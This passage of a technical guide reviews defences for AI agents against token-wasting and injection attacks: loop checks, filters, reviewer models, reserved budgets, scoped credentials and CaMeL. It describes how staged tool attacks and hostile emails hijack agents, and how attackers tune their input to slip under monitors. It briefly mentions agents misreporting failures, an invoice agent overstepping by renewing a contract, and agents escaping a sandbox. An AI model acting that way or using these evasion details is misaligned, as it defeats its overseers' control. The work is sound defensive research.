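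Gemini models looped more often when their histories had been summarized. An attack that fills the context could therefore trigger a summary, after which the agent might start repeating itself without further prompting. To someone reading the record later, this would look like an ordinary fault.

### Filters on incoming text

An input filter examines text before the model acts on it. One common kind uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the text. Garbled text scores higher than fluent text.

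Zhou and colleagues tested this kind of filter on their staged tool attack from *Beyond Max Tokens*. They scored the user's request and the tool's first response and kept the higher score. They set the alarm threshold at the highest score among the descriptions of the original, harmless tools. Across the three small models used for scoring, the thresholds ranged from 39 to 94, while the attack averaged between 11 and 15. The filter failed because the attacker's text was fluent. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the attack would probably flag a lot of normal text, since a legitimate invoice full of part numbers could score higher than the attack.

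A filter that looks for planted instructions would have found nothing in the *OverServe* status check, because the check contained no instruction to repeat anything.

### Checks for repeated actions

A repeated-action check compares the agent's newest tool call with its recent ones. In the usual version, a sliding-window rule, the host raises an alarm if the newest call appears, with the same tool and arguments, at least r times among the latest w calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system with w = 20 and r = 3. At the first alarm, the host skips the call and adds a warning to the agent's context. If the agent tries the same call again, the host pauses and asks the user. An unattended run has no user to ask, so its developer has to choose another response, such as ending the run.

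In the earlier example of the rejected payment, the agent filed the same request every other step, starting at step 6, so the rule would have raised an alarm at step 10, halfway through the run.

Legitimate work can also require identical calls, such as when an agent checks ten times whether a bank transfer has cleared. The host can reduce false alarms by requiring the results to match too, as in Chen and colleagues' definition, but an agent that keeps receiving "pending" still triggers the alarm. The stricter rule also misses the *OverServe* attack, because each check returned something new. Neither rule detects the staged tools, because each call contains a different stage number.

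Some developers therefore look for near-repeats. *CANDID* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a screen, has rules for clicks close to the same point, repeated scrolling or waiting, and cycles of two to four actions. The cycle rule fits the payment run, which alternated between reading the note and filing the request. But the scrolling rule can also fit an agent reading a long contract. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) compares whole stretches of a run and raises an alarm when they are roughly similar. A programmer's agent that edits and tests code ten times can trigger this alarm even if it fixes a fault each time. The alarm is suitably cautious, since the agent only receives a warning that it may be making too little progress and a suggestion for a different next step.

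Stopping every run that loops would also stop many that would have succeeded. Across six Qwen and Gemini models, an average of 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of runs that didn't loop. About four in ten looping runs therefore still succeeded, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, just over half did.

Blocking only the repeated calls is gentler, but it didn't help Qwen3-8B much. The blocker refused each repeated call and returned the earlier result, but the model still proposed such calls in 71.3% of tasks, and its average run shortened only from 15.00 steps to 14.71. Chen and colleagues had more success training the model to prefer the action that had eventually got it out of a loop. The share of runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%. They designed this training for honest mistakes, but it could also help detection, because repetition would be a stronger warning sign if honest agents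 rarely repeated themselves.

### Checks for progress

A progress check measures whether the task is any closer to completion. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the host divides the task into subtasks before the run and counts each as complete only after checking the result in a trusted system, such as the company's order records. The host doesn't accept statements from the agent or its tools as evidence, which matters because the staged tools in *Beyond Max Tokens* report progress at every stage while delivering nothing.

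For the payment agent, the host could count accepted payments and raise an alarm after ten steps without a new one. In the run with the rejected payment, the finance system accepted its last payment at step 5, so the alarm would come at step 15. The rule would miss the six-stage verification because the agent files a successful payment at step 10 of that run. It could also flag a harmless run in which the agent spent a long time looking for a missing order number.

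The method needs something trustworthy to measure. Research into a supplier's reputation lacks this, and a code scanner such as IAL-Scan can't provide it.

### Growth and cost thresholds

Token use and spending are easier to measure than progress. One safeguard in *Persistent Billable State* monitors how much the model's input grows from one call to the next. At its middle setting, it raises an alarm if the input grows by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than both 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues found only two false alarms in 1,050 honest runs, both in runs that had started with unusually little text.

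In the payment workflow, a genuine 50,000-token contract would set off this alarm immediately, but the run with the rejected payment would not, because each result added only about 2,000 tokens. The check therefore detects sudden growth but misses a long series of ordinary steps.

Those steps can trigger fixed limits on a run's length or cost, but these limits also interrupt legitimate work. In one test, a limit of five consecutive turns with tool calls stopped all 60 legitimate workflows, each of which needed 8 to 12 steps. In another, a $0.10 limit stopped 9 of 24 legitimate workflows, each after it had completed nine of its ten milestones.

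The same $0.10 threshold looked much better on shorter tasks, where it separated 51 of 69 attacked runs from all nine honest ones. A company that tested a threshold only on its short tasks could overestimate how well it works.

A company could instead compare each run's cost with the usual cost of that task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) studied coding agents and found that the cost of runs of the same task had a median geometric standard deviation of 1.34. If costs follow a log-normal distribution, an alarm set two standard deviations above the median, at 1.8 times the median cost, would flag about 2% of runs with no attack. A typical extra question from the *LeechHijack* attack would add far too little cost to trigger the alarm.

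The margin also has to grow with the cost of the task. In the same study, if a task cost ten times as much on average, its cost varied about twelve times as much in dollars. A margin of 50 cents might be more than enough for a cheap task but cause constant false alarms for an expensive one.

Zhou and colleagues also recommend comparing tool use with normal behaviour. If the bank verification service had always needed one call and suddenly needed six, a count of calls per tool would reveal the change even if the total cost of the run looked normal. This comparison doesn't work for a tool that has needed six calls since the company installed it.

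### Tracing at the level of the operating system

The checks above use the host's own records, which may be incomplete, as with the hidden loop in Bisheng. System-level tracing can fill such gaps by recording what the agent's programs do on the machine.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring tool built on eBPF, a Linux feature that can run small programs inside the core of the operating system. The tool records the agent's decrypted messages to and from the model, the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. It links a model's reply to a later event by checking whether the agent's process or one of its descendants caused the event, whether the event followed within a fraction of a second, and whether the reply and the event share details such as a file name. A second language model then reads the combined record and explains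 anything suspicious.

In one case study, a research agent built with CrewAI and GPT-4o-mini kept calling a web search tool with incorrect arguments, retrying each time it got the same error. The monitors detected unusual resource use, and the second model correctly identified a persistent tool error. The researchers also tested a planted instruction that made a coding agent send out a password file. The monitoring tool reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and the second model identified the attack.

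The tracing increased the running time of three programming jobs by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. The agent was Claude Code with a Claude 4 model, and each job ran three times with tracing and three times without. These figures don't include the second model's analysis.

These are single demonstrations, so they don't establish how often the tool would raise a false alarm or miss a loop. No attacker caused the loop, but a supplier's server that returned errors on purpose could produce the same record. Zheng and colleagues' method also covers only the machine where the agent runs, so a company can't use it to see what happens on an outside supplier's server.

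### Models that review the trajectory

A reviewing model can compare the whole trajectory with the task, which a simple rule can't do. But its findings depend on what it has learned to detect.

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of review against their staged tools: asking the agent's own model whether it should abort because of suspicious behaviour, and giving full trajectories to two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3. Each method flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs. All three models were much better at flagging decoy puzzles adapted from Kumar and colleagues' attack, which had nothing to do with the user's task. The staged calls looked like a required part of the procedure. The safety models judge whether content is dangerous, so they are unlikely to flag a long list of numbers.

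In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a reviewer model to look for faulty procedure instead. To create faulty examples, they inserted errors into correct trajectories and had a language model continue from there. The errors included wrong actions, loops and detours that didn't affect the result, and work that continued after the task was finished or had become impossible. The dataset has 63,484 trajectories, half of them normal. The table compares the trained reviewer with models that had no special training. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of faulty trajectories that were flagged.

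| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Identified the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD (trained Qwen3-4B) | 82.90% | 82.49% | 53.75% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.07% | 68.97% | 5.54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.16% | 69.60% | 5.81% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.64% | 64.66% | 9.07% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 67.78% | 28.46% | 3.28% |

The untrained models tended to treat the agent's actions as valid. In one example, an agent cleaned the same object twice. The untrained model missed the repetition because the agent still reached its goal, but TrajAD flagged it. All of these reviewing models are small, and a leading model from late 2026 would probably do better even without special training.

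TrajAD still found the exact step in only about half the cases, which limits its use for rolling a run back to before the error. On a type of task excluded from its training, it detected faults about as well as a version trained on that task, but found the exact step in 38.25% of cases instead of 52.54%. The faults were also artificial, and a loop that researchers inserted into a finished trajectory may be easier to recognize than one that an attacker has given a plausible reason. Precision would also be lower in practice, because half the test runs were faulty and faults are less common in real runs.

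Reviewing models use additional tokens and time, and attackers can overload them too. Zhang, Xia and colleagues note this in discussing *From Shield to Target*, in which the hostile text arrived through documents, tool results, agents' messages and shared memory.

### Reviewing only selected actions

Reviewing fewer actions reduces that cost. The system in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses simple rules to select risky actions, such as sending data out after the agent has read something sensitive. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviews each selected action, along with the recent record, before the host carries it out. The system flags a run after one verdict of "malicious" or three of "suspicious".

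The researchers let a language model refine the rules and the reviewer's instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed attacks and false alarms. They then tested the system on 149 recorded runs in which older models, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, did workplace tasks. The agent had done something unsafe in 81 of them.

| What the model reviewed | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
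|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Selected actions, original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Selected actions, refined rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Selective review with the refined rules used 69% fewer tokens than full review and produced half as many false alarms, but it detected fewer unsafe runs. It missed ten unsafe runs that full review caught. In five of them, the rules skipped the important action. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which the record identified only by number, so the rules could not distinguish what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the model reviewed the relevant actions but rated them as less serious than they were.

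The researchers counted it as a detection whenever the model's provider refused to process a review because the record contained harmful material. Of the 59 unsafe runs that selective review flagged, 14 were flagged only because of a refusal. Without those 14, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. The 5.9% comes from only four false alarms in 68 safe runs. On a separate set of 33 safe runs, used to check the system before the final test, the rate was 24.2%. The researchers also left out runs that had two conflicting safety labels, so the test probably contained fewer borderline cases than a company would encounter.

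### Why most alarms would be false

More than half of the runs in that test were unsafe, whereas attacks on a real workflow are probably rare. Suppose 10 of a company's 100,000 runs are attacked. At the rates for selective review, the system would raise

10 × 0.728 ≈ 7 true alarms

99,990 × 0.059 ≈ 5,900 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 800 would be real. Full review would find about one more attack and raise about 11,800 false alarms. Zhang, Yang and Xu measured unsafe actions, not cost attacks, so these figures only illustrate the problem. Cost attacks could be harder to detect because the individual actions are often harmless.

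At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 490 hours to check 5,900 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 14,000. A test with 68 safe runs is far too small to establish such a rate, even if it produces no false alarms. The growth check described earlier raised only 2 false alarms in 1,050 runs, but at that rate it would still raise about 190 in 100,000 runs.

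Review can also cost more than the attacks. At 14,600 tokens per run, selective review of 100,000 runs would use 1.46 billion tokens, or $2,920 at $2 per million tokens. The most expensive priced run in *Persistent Billable State* cost $3.404, so ten attacks of that size would cost about $34. Review makes more sense if it also prevents fraudulent payments or other harm that costs far more than the tokens.

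The damage from a false alarm depends on what the host does next. Adding a warning to the agent's context does little harm if the run is legitimate. Automatically ending every flagged run would interrupt about 5,900 legitimate runs to stop seven attacks. A hard budget limits the loss without requiring the host to diagnose the cause.

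## Budgets and limits that hold under attack

A hard budget works without anyone having to determine whether a run has been compromised, but it sometimes ends a legitimate run. It fails if content the agent reads can raise the limit or if the agent's own actions can reset it.

### Why the model can't be its own limit

The simplest way to set a budget is to instruct the agent to spend no more than 50 cents on each email. But that instruction is only text in the model's context, as is the supplier's email, whose sender could claim that the accounts department has approved a larger budget. The model would also have to track its own spending, which models do badly.

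In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on puzzles, research questions, coding and warehouse management. They replayed each model's recorded runs turn by turn and asked that model how much more it would need to finish, or whether the task had become impossible. On every kind of task, each model guessed too low more often than too high. In runs that went on to fail, models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

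The models' warnings are still useful. Stopping a run once the model declared its task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) also found that training can teach an agent to work within a stated number of steps, tokens or calls to outside services. But an attacker can try to persuade the model not to stop, as in termination poisoning, so the host needs its own limit.

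An email cannot change a counter that the host application keeps outside the model's context. Zhang and colleagues reported the attacks in *Persistent Billable State* to the maintainers of the MCP toolkit for Python, who closed the report and replied that the host application is responsible for limiting what goes back to the model.

### Why the host should check before each call

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents of agents overspending, drawn from public bug reports on 21 projects. One user reported an unintended bill of about $2,150, and another spent $235 in four days because of a loop in Claude Code. Khan searched for such reports, so the number doesn't show how common overspending is. No one prevented any of the 63 overruns before a user had paid for it.

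Khan also ran a retry loop under several kinds of limit, with a spending cap of about half a cent. With only a step limit, spending exceeded the cap by as much as 1,395%. Tools that added up the cost after each call stopped one call too late. Only the method that reserved the money before each call never exceeded the cap. The small cap exaggerates these differences because a single call can exceed it, but one call can be expensive in practice too. At $2 per million input tokens, a call with a million of them costs $2.

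Before each call, the host reserves the price of the input tokens plus the price of the longest reply it will allow. If the remaining budget can't cover that amount, the host doesn't send the call. Otherwise, it sends the call and then returns any unused money to the budget.

Suppose the payment agent has a budget of 50 cents per run. In the run that keeps retrying a rejected payment, the input for the first 14 calls costs about 45 cents. The 15th call would send 31,000 tokens and cost another 6 cents, bringing the total to about 51 cents before the model generates any output. The host can refuse this call if it reserves the input cost against the budget before sending it, but if it checks the budget only afterwards, the money has already been spent.

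Reservation ties up more money than the agent spends. Khan's default method reserved a median of 2.5 times the actual cost. Using exact token counts brought the ratio close to 1 but added one to two seconds per call. The method also fails for some reasoning models, because their providers bill for hidden reasoning that the limit on reply length doesn't cover. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's reasoning controls. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that halting a call partway would require support from the model's provider, so the host can't easily correct a bad estimate during the call.

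### What each cap misses, and how caps reset

| Limit | What it bounds | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Calls to the model | Long results, long replies, many tool calls in one step |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Fees for outside tools, disk space |
| Money | The bill, if prices and usage reports are correct | Delays to other work |
| Time | How long a run occupies a worker | Many fast or parallel calls |
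| Result size | Text that one tool result adds | Many small results |
| Retries | Repeats of a failed call | New calls with slightly different arguments |

A company therefore needs several caps, and none of them must reset after a restart. If the host allows 440,000 tokens per run and automatically retries every failed run once, the real limit is 880,000. Subagents can multiply it if each gets a full budget, as in the earlier example with 40 runs. The host can prevent both by setting one budget per email instead of per run, and by making each agent give its subagents a share of its budget.

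Even a shared budget can fail if two agents use it at the same moment. If both read that 10 cents remain and each then makes a 10-cent call, together they spend 20 cents. Khan reproduced this error, and the agents overspent in all 30 trials. They never overspent when the program let only one agent at a time check and update the balance.

Timeouts can cause subtler budget overruns. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a coordinator with a budget of two payments that assigns one each to agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. After a timeout, the coordinator assumes that A has failed and gives its unused payment to B, which spends it. Then A's original request goes through, bringing the total to three payments.

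Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep a payment charged to the budget until there is proof that it didn't happen, however long that takes. This is safe but can leave part of the budget locked permanently if nobody can determine whether the payment happened.

### Four safeguards and a compressed history

In *Persistent Billable State*, the host applies four safeguards before sending a tool result back to the model. Zhang and colleagues tested three settings.

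| Safeguard | Strict | Middle | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt size, per session and per call | 20,000 and 8,000 tokens | 50,000 and 20,000 | 200,000 and 100,000 |
| Growth from one call to the next | 5,000 tokens, or 2 times the first call | 10,000, or 3 times | 50,000, or 10 times |
| Tool use, turns in a row and total calls | 3 and 10 | 5 and 15 | 10 and 30 |
| Total spending | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

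The comparison with the first call applies only when growth exceeds 2,000 tokens. An ordinary payment run would barely fit at the middle setting, because it makes tool calls in five consecutive steps and its input alone costs 9.6 cents at $2 per million tokens.

The researchers first applied the safeguards to recorded token counts from 41 attacks, without calling a model, and every setting stopped all 41. The growth check contributed the most. Without it, the other safeguards stopped five of the six attack variants two to four turns later and let through 4 to 15 times as much. A fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens also blocked all six variants without stopping any honest run, but it acted later, after 26% of the attack had got through, compared with 5% for a slightly adjusted growth check.

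Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, but an attacker who knew the rules would keep the growth below the limit. Zhang and colleagues constructed six sequences that stayed below it, and the other safeguards stopped them all. The most expensive cost $0.105, exceeding the $0.10 spending limit because the spending safeguard adds the cost of each call afterwards instead of reserving it beforehand.

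In live tests, the safeguards stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions before the next call to the model, and a provider's limit on message size stopped the other two. In a separate test with a Mistral model and MCP tools, the safeguards blocked all 10 attack sessions, and the agent completed all 20 honest tasks. With so few sessions, the true failure rates could be as high as about 26% for attacks and 14% for honest tasks, at 95% confidence. The honest tasks had only four steps, too few to reach the limit of five turns in a row that had interrupted all 60 of the longer workflows.

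Zhang and colleagues then made that limit depend on how the history was growing. The revised limit interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the full set of safeguards still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But they had designed the change around those same workflows, and the spending limit still interrupted seven of them.

Another test released money in stages. Each run started with a limit of 10 cents, which could rise to 13 and then 16 once the host had verified enough milestones. The agent completed 22 of 24 workflows with this budget, compared with 13 under a fixed limit of 10 cents. The staged budget was also larger, so the extra money may explain the improvement.

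History compression makes each further call cheaper without needing an extra call to a model. It also loses far less than deleting old results (see the earlier section on costs). In a small related test, the host removed the attacker's padding before the next call, and by the fourth call the input was within 8 tokens of an honest run's. This was an easy case because the researchers had written the padding themselves.

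Few public MCP projects have safeguards like these. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen repositories for MCP servers and connections, and found a verified safeguard in 17 of them (17.9%). Nine limited repeated steps or calls, seven limited the rate of requests, five limited the amount of text, and one limited cost. Some had more than one kind of limit, but none had all four. Agents that use the other 78 projects may still have limits, because the host is a separate program and may have its own. The audit also couldn't detect limits that a company sets when it installs the software. But a company that connects its agent to a public MCP server shouldn't expect the server to limit its costs.

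### Bounded Autonomy, step by step

The host in *Bounded Autonomy* goes further by giving the agent money for the next part of a job only after verifying the previous part.

One approach starts with a fixed task graph, which lists the subtasks and which ones depend on others. For a single invoice, the subtasks might be to match it to an order, check the bank details and file the payment. Each subtask has its own permitted tools, completion test and budget. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't add new ones, so an email can't increase the total budget by creating more subtasks.

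When the agent finishes a subtask, the host verifies the result independently. For the payment, it would look for an accepted request in the finance system. If the check passes, the host unlocks the next subtask and replaces the old conversation with a short handoff note, which a program writes from verified facts. If the note is too long, the host rejects it, because shortening it could drop a permission or an unfinished duty.

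Each subtask gets its budget once. In the paper's experiments, the budget was

B = 1.02 × max(D, q)

where D is a high estimate of what a subtask needs, based on honest runs, and q is the most that its first call could use. If D is 60,000 tokens and q is 25,000, the budget is 61,200 tokens. Retrying the subtask, restarting the agent or renaming it doesn't create a new budget. If the overall budget can't cover this amount, the host refuses to start the subtask instead of giving it less.

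The host then reserves tokens before every model call, much as in Khan's method, and keeps the reservation in place if it can't tell what happened to the call. At any moment, the cap for the whole run equals

tokens used + tokens reserved + subtask budgets + unassigned tokens + recovery pool

with the subtask budgets counted as what remains of them. Tokens can move between these accounts, but nothing the agent does can increase the sum.

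The recovery pool is for subtasks that run out of money or get stuck. In the experiments, it contained 10% of the cap and allowed at most three attempts per run. All subtasks share the pool, and nothing refills it. Before a recovery attempt, the host freezes the run and checks which actions took effect. It then gives the agent a new context built from verified facts, leaving out suspicious tool results.

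In the example of the rejected payment, the finance system never shows the second payment as accepted, so the subtask for that payment stays incomplete whatever the supplier writes in the delivery note. Either the host detects the repeated failure or the subtask runs out of money. Recovering from a repeated error requires new trusted evidence, and there is none because the order total hasn't changed. The run therefore ends with the first payment intact.

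The fixed graph could be awkward for this workflow, though. An email may contain one invoice or fifteen, so the host would need to count them before the agent starts.

### Results with and without attacks

The researchers tested the system on 127 customer-service and similar tasks, using Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They compared it with an agent that had the same task graph but no budgets, completion checks or recovery.

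Without an attack, the protection had little overall effect on task success or token use. Qwen completed 76% of tasks with or without it and used 0.2% more tokens with it. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 83% to 86%, and its token use fell by 1.4%. On telecom tasks, however, token use rose by 9.1% for Qwen and 4.6% for DeepSeek.

The next table shows Qwen's results under the strongest version of each attack. Without an attack, it used about 180,000 tokens per task.

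| Attack | Tokens, unprotected | Tokens, protected | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding added up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% to 43% |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% to 48% |

The task itself needs about 180,000 tokens, so the waste above that level is a better measure of the defence. The defence removed about 96% of this waste for the large result and 65% for the padding, but only 30% for the false errors. A false error adds little text, and the agent has a legitimate reason to retry. The results for DeepSeek followed the same pattern, and token use for the large result fell from about 720,000 to 186,000.

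Without recovery, Qwen's success rate across all attack strengths would have been 21% instead of 58% for padding, 23% instead of 64% for large results, and 31% instead of 55% for false errors. A host that only cut off runs would have saved tokens but let the attacker stop most of the work.

The attacks in these tests were fairly mild. The attacker could inject at most four errors or pieces of padding, or one large result, and didn't adapt to the defence. A supplier's server could return errors indefinitely. In that case the cap would still limit the bill, but the success rate might be lower.

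That cap holds only if the host and its records are secure and the agent has no way to call a model or tool directly. The provider must count tokens accurately and enforce the limit on replies, but Khan found that some reasoning models don't respect that limit. The company also needs a trusted system where it can verify each subtask. The token budget doesn't cover other resources, so the researchers set separate limits of 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes per run.

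### Choosing a budget for the payment agent

A token budget must be large enough for the agent to process unusual but genuine invoices, but a larger budget also lets an attacker waste more tokens. An ordinary payment run uses 48,000 input tokens. Suppose a genuine email contains five invoices. If the agent needs three steps for each invoice, plus one each to fetch the email, check the bank details and write the summary, the run takes 18 steps and uses 360,000 tokens.

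| Budget per run | One invoice | Five invoices | Most an attacker can use per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | Finishes | Stops after two payments | 99,000 tokens (20 cents) |
| 400,000 tokens | Finishes | Finishes | 399,000 tokens (80 cents) |

If an attacker sends 1,000 emails a day, the tight budget limits the daily loss to about $200 and the loose one to about $800. A $50 daily cap on the whole workflow would limit the loss further, but with the loose budget, 63 hostile emails would exhaust it, and honest suppliers would have to wait until the next day. The company could keep a separate daily budget for suppliers it has paid before, so that strangers couldn't use up all the money.

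Harder tasks can also be given larger budgets. Shapira and colleagues suggest estimating a task's complexity from the user's original instruction and limiting the number of actions the agent can take to match. A request to summarize a page would allow only a few actions, so an agent that started visiting other sites would soon run out. They warn that strict quotas can disrupt exploratory work. The estimate has to be made before the agent reads any outside text, or an attacker can influence it.

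Coding tests by Bai and colleagues showed that a problem's difficulty is a poor guide to token use. But in the same tests, accuracy on a given problem rose only slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. Cutting off the most expensive runs might therefore lose fewer correct answers than their cost suggests.

Running a task once as a trial gives a better estimate of its cost than predicting it without a trial. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* tested Kimi K3 on five coding tasks, with different instructions and amounts of reasoning. Cost predictions for a new task based only on the other tasks had a median error of 161%. One trial run of the new task, which cost 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%. With one trial run, a budget still had to be 1.9 times the prediction to cover the cost in 90% of cases. Ten trial runs lowered that multiple only to 1.7.

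The payment company already has records of past runs, so it could base the budget on the number of attached invoices. But a sender could get a larger budget by attaching five fake invoices, so the company would still need a maximum budget per email.

### What a stopped run should leave behind

Frameworks offer little help when a run reaches its limit. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's agent software, who said of this case, "We don't have anything amazing here right now". The host should at least save the state of the run after each step, so someone can resume it without repeating the work.

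Before anything resumes, the host has to find out what happened to each action. Under the rule in *Bounded Autonomy*, if a payment went through, the host keeps it and doesn't repeat it. If the payment definitely didn't happen, the agent may try again. If the outcome is unknown, the host checks the finance system and forbids a retry if the outcome is still unknown.

Zhu and Wang add a safeguard against duplicate payments. Each payment request has an identifier that stays the same when the agent sends it again, and the receiving system accepts that identifier only once. This would stop the restarted run in the earlier example from paying the first invoice twice, if the host creates the identifier from the invoice. A restarted agent that made up its own identifier could still pay twice.

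Some partial changes should be undone. If the agent locked an order before a payment that never went through, the host should unlock the order so that someone else can process the invoice. But if the agent correctly paid the first of two invoices, that payment should stay. A mistaken payment is hard to undo once the money has gone, so Zhu and Wang consider compensation weaker than prevention for such actions.

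The host should also write the final report itself, because the model may have no budget left and agents often misreport their failures. For the run with the rejected payment, the report could state that the finance system accepted the first invoice but rejected the second eight times because the amount didn't match the order, and that the run stopped at its limit. The host should mark the job as incomplete so that no other program counts it as a success or automatically restarts it with a new budget.

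## Restricting permissions and reserving approval for selected actions

To limit harm such as fraudulent payments, a company has to restrict what the agent can do and then decide which of the remaining actions need a person's approval. A budget that limits how much a run can cost is not enough, because filing a fraudulent payment takes no more tokens than filing a legitimate one.

### Credentials that fit the task

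If the payment agent logs in to the finance system with a clerk's account, anyone who hijacks the agent can do whatever the clerk can, which may include changing suppliers' bank details. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its work requires. OWASP warns that an agent can get too much access by accident when it inherits the permissions of the user session or service account it runs under.

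OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for one task and one destination. Each task gets a token that records who started the task and its purpose. The host exchanges this token for narrower credentials as the work proceeds. A separate service can store the credentials outside the model's context, so a hostile email can't cause the model to reveal them. The payment agent might get a credential that lasts ten minutes and lets it file payments to existing suppliers but not change a bank account.

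Giving a credential a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use it, but a hijacked agent can still misuse it while it is valid. After an incident, a security team has to both stop the agent and revoke its credentials, because the credentials may still work elsewhere after the agent stops, and revoking them doesn't stop work that is already under way.

A valid credential doesn't prove that the company wanted the action. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to pay for the renewal so it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A clerk would recognize a new commitment and ask a manager, while a conventional program would stop because no rule covered the case. The finance system could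 prevent this by rejecting any payment that doesn't refer to an approved order.

### Isolation and delay

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Because attachments come from strangers, the payment agent could open them in a sandbox with no network access. The rest of its work needs only the mailbox, the order database and the finance system, so the company could block every other address. This would stop a script hidden in a skill from sending price lists to an outside server.

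The agent could still leak a price in a payment reference, because payments have to leave the company. Isolation also depends on the security of each permitted connection. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped through an internal package service. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because developers have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

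Some actions need less protection because people can undo them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files in the project folder without a check when it runs in auto mode, since version control records each change for later review. Payments can't be restored from such a record, but the company can leave time to cancel them. It already pays in a nightly batch, and it could hold the first payment to any new account for two days. The delay helps only if a person or program examines the payment before the delay ends.

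OpenAI suggests assessing an agent by its maximum completed effect, the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else makes an independent decision. If the finance system pays every request it receives, a hijacked payment agent could empty the company's account overnight, whereas a nightly cap would limit the loss to, say, 20,000 euros a night. Limits on what an agent can pay or change do little to prevent overload, because an agent with read-only access can still query the order database until it reaches its step limit.

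### How CaMeL keeps an email from choosing the next step

A hijacked agent with restricted access can still misuse the tools it needs. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents outside text from deciding which tools the agent uses. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

CaMeL uses two models. A privileged model, which never receives the email, reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. When the plan requires a value from the email, such as an order number, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns the value in a fixed format. An instruction planted in the email can change that value but can't add a step to the plan.

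A false value can do damage by itself, for example if the quarantined model returns the attacker's bank account as the supplier's. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and the labels carry over to anything calculated from that value. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

A policy that refuses any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted text would block the payment requested in the hostile email described earlier, because the new account number came from that email. It would also block payments for honest invoices, since their amounts arrive by email too. The company could instead take the amount from the order and the account from the supplier file, using the email only for the order number. A strict system might still refuse the payment, because the email determined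 which order the program looked up. Someone would then have to write an exception for that lookup.

The design should also make some overload attacks harder. The privileged model never reads emails, so an attacker can't use one to make it treat finished work as unfinished. The restricted Python also excludes loops that run until some condition changes. But a plan can still repeat a step for each item in a list, and a supplier could make that list long by sending an invoice with 5,000 lines, so the interpreter would still need to limit repetitions.

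### The tasks that CaMeL loses

CaMeL blocks some legitimate work. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that it completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. They also note that the second model adds delay, which could exceed ten seconds when the agent processes ten emails.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models against an attacker that revised its text over six rounds and learned only whether each attempt had worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. With CaMeL in place, no attack succeeded in the banking or workplace-chat tasks, and fewer than 6% succeeded in the travel tasks. But it also reduced useful work the most on four of the five models. The table shows the share of tasks completed with and without CaMeL when there was no attack.

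| Model | Banking | Workplace chat | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.3% to 43.8% | 95.2% to 23.8% | 55.0% to 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% to 37.5% | 81.0% to 23.8% | 60.0% to 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93.8% to 37.5% | 95.2% to 19.0% | 80.0% to 60.0% |

The chat tasks probably suffered most because many of them require the agent to act on outside text. In one, the agent must find a colleague's email address on her website and invite her to the chat. A policy against untrusted arguments would block that invitation, even though the user wanted it sent.

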